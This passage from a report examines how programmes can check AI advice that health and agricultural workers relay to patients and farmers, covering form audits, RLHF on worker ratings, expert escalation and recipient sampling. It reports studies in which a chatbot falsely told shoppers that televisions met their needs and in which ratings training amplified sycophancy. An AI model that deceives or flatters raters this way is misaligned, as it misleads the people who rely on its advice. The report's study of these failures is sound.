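Another approach is to inspect the advice without waiting for a complaint. Plantwise, a programme of the nonprofit CABI, supports clinics, often held at markets, where extension workers trained as "plant doctors" diagnose farmers' crop problems. The plant doctors record the crop, symptoms, diagnosis and advice on a form.

Plantwise's *Data validation and analysis* (2014) explains how to check these forms. The reviewer first checks that there is a diagnosis, how specific it is, and whether the pest occurs on that crop in that country. The reviewer also checks whether the symptoms support the diagnosis and whether they could have many other causes. A diagnosis of "wilt" fails because wilt is a symptom. If the pest is implausible, the reviewer rejects the diagnosis but also follows it up, because the pest might be a new arrival. The reviewer then asks whether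 the advice would be effective, safe and practical, including whether it recommends unregistered or banned chemicals.

Such checks find problems that nobody has reported. Reviewers applied five criteria to the registers of five Ugandan clinics from 2006 to 2010 and rejected 56% of the diagnoses. The share of wrong diagnoses may have been different, because a plant doctor can recognise a disease but describe it badly, and a reviewer who never sees the plant may accept a wrong diagnosis if the description is convincing. A later study of farmers' responses to clinic advice found relatively few misdiagnoses, according to PlantwisePlus Blog (2018), and plant doctors could consult experts through WhatsApp groups.

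Record checks also miss what workers don't write down. In Rwanda, a paper form took about 15 minutes to fill in, and plant doctors often skipped it when several farmers had the same problem. Reports can also arrive after the farmer has harvested the crop. PlantwisePlus Blog (2015) describes a Kenyan pilot in which 60 plant doctors used tablets, which cut the reporting time from about 100 days to 20.

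A chatbot records its answers automatically and immediately, so an expert could review a random sample every week. But the expert would see only the text and would not know whether the worker had described the plant correctly or what the farmer heard.

### When workers' feedback trains the model

Programmes also collect ratings, which take less effort than error reports and are far more numerous. Developers can use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. When workers relay an answer, they are rating advice whose consequences fall on somebody else.

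In Kano, the workers' ratings would have been a poor guide. The workers said that the model helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, but the physicians who examined those patients found little improvement in the plans. The workers approved almost every set of comments, so their ratings were of little use for telling good comments from bad. At the end, 44% of the workers complained that the advice was too vague, and 44% that it was too wordy. Training the model to please them might make its answers shorter and more definite, but with fewer of the caveats that a patient needs.

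Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show mathematically why the choice of raters matters. Under their assumptions, training on pooled ratings has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. Suppose 70% of workers prefer an answer that leaves out the wait between spraying and harvest, but only 20% of farmers do. A model trained on workers' ratings would behave as if it gave the shorter answer 70% of the time. If half the ratings came from farmers, the figure would be 45%. The result assumes that the questions in training resemble those in use and that a fixed set of features captures everyone's preferences. Most workers care about recipients, but when all the ratings come from workers, recipients' interests count only as far as workers understand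 and share them.

Workers' feedback is still useful, at least as evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that a rater can extend the developers' own judgement, provide evidence, or exercise legitimate authority over how the model behaves. An agent who reports that no local shop sells a product provides evidence, but nobody has given him authority to decide for farmers that answers should omit precautions.

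Ratings given too early can mislead, even when they come from the person affected. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with another language model playing the customers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. When customers rated the conversation straight away, training raised their satisfaction but reduced the value they got, until they would have done better on average to buy nothing. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions met a customer's request for a very sharp picture. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and value rose.

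A worker may never learn what happened to a patient, unlike a shopper, who eventually finds out what a new television can do. Asking the worker to rate the AI's advice a week later would help only if she had seen the patient again or heard from the family.

Ratings may also teach a model to agree with the person who gives them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour answers that match their own assumptions, training can amplify agreement even when those assumptions are false. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts how OpenAI traced one such problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model at Penda's clinics already endorsed some of the workers' mistakes when it gave second opinions, and training on their ratings could lead it to endorse more.

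However, leaving ratings out of training would not be enough to prevent excessive agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models after each stage of training. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learn from example answers. Developers who use workers' edited answers as examples should therefore check them as carefully as they would ratings.

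In Ghana, Li and colleagues log officers' edits and use them to revise the system's prompts, search indexes and stored answers. An edit is more informative than a rating because it includes a replacement, but the replacement may be wrong. If the ASHA who disagreed about iron tablets had edited the chatbot's answer, she would have replaced correct advice with her own mistake, and her supervisor would have approved it.

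No published study appears to have trained a model on frontline workers' ratings and then measured what happened to recipients.

### Sending unanswered questions to experts

ASHABot is updated using questions it cannot answer, so updates do not depend on workers noticing its errors. Ramjee and colleagues built it with Khushi Baby, a nongovernmental organisation in Rajasthan, using GPT-4 and a collection of official manuals and other documents. If the chatbot cannot find an answer in the collection, it says so and sends the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. When at least three of them agree, the ASHA gets their answer. Doctors approve additions before they are included in the collection.

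The researchers tested this with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives over 107 days in 2024. The chatbot could not answer 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 of those. Agreement took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives ignored most of the system's requests. They got no reward for replying, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing an answer. They wanted to know whether their answers were correct, but the chatbot thanked them for every reply, right or wrong.

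A more serious weakness is that the automatic route never sends a confident wrong answer to an expert. In an earlier pilot, Khushi Baby's staff read the replies to 374 questions and found 75 cases of "I don't know", 17 incomplete answers and nine inaccurate ones. The automatic route would have forwarded the 75 but none of the other 26. The 75 mostly resulted from transcription and translation errors. Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government documents, such as inconsistent doses. The team corrected those discrepancies without changing the language model.

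If the chatbot was wrong as often in the main trial as in the pilot, about 40 of its 1,348 answers were inaccurate. None of the ASHAs mentioned an inaccurate answer in interviews. When the chatbot asked whether an answer was helpful, 95.7% of replies were "yes", almost the same approval rate as in Kano.

Closer monitoring could also discourage ASHAs from asking questions. Ramjee and colleagues withheld the ASHAs' conversations from their supervisors so that the ASHAs would feel free to ask basic or sensitive questions. Supervisors who could read the log might find more of the chatbot's mistakes, but an ASHA who had mixed up two vaccines might no longer ask about it.

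### Asking recipients and re-examining cases

Few developers consult people who are affected by their AI systems but don't use them. In a survey of AI practitioners, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that 32% thought their system affected such people, but only 11% had involved them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not using the system. However, these incidents include deepfakes, so they are weak evidence of how often relayed advice does harm.

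A programme could telephone or visit a random sample of recipients, much as Penda called its patients. It could ask them what the worker recommended, whether they followed the advice and what happened next. Random selection would include people who never complain and people who have not noticed anything wrong. Someone other than the worker should ask the questions, because a farmer may not want to criticise her agent to his face.

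Recipients usually cannot judge whether a dose was right, so an expert also needs to re-examine some cases. In Kano, physicians saw every patient after the health worker did, but that is too expensive for routine use. A programme could instead send a vet or an agronomist to a small random sample of cases soon after the worker's visit. The expert should make a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, to avoid copying its mistakes.

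Experts could detect a fall in the error rate, which voluntary reports cannot show, by re-examining a moderate sample of cases. With 900 cases in each of two years, the programme would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

But random samples are poor at finding rare, dangerous answers. If one answer in 10,000 were potentially fatal, 100,000 answers would include ten of them, and a random sample of 900 would have only a 9% chance of including any. Sampling answers about drug doses more heavily would improve the odds, but a programme would still need workers and recipients to report serious harm as soon as they see it.

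Following up recipients could also uncover bad advice from a caseworker who consults a chatbot privately, though probably not where the advice came from.
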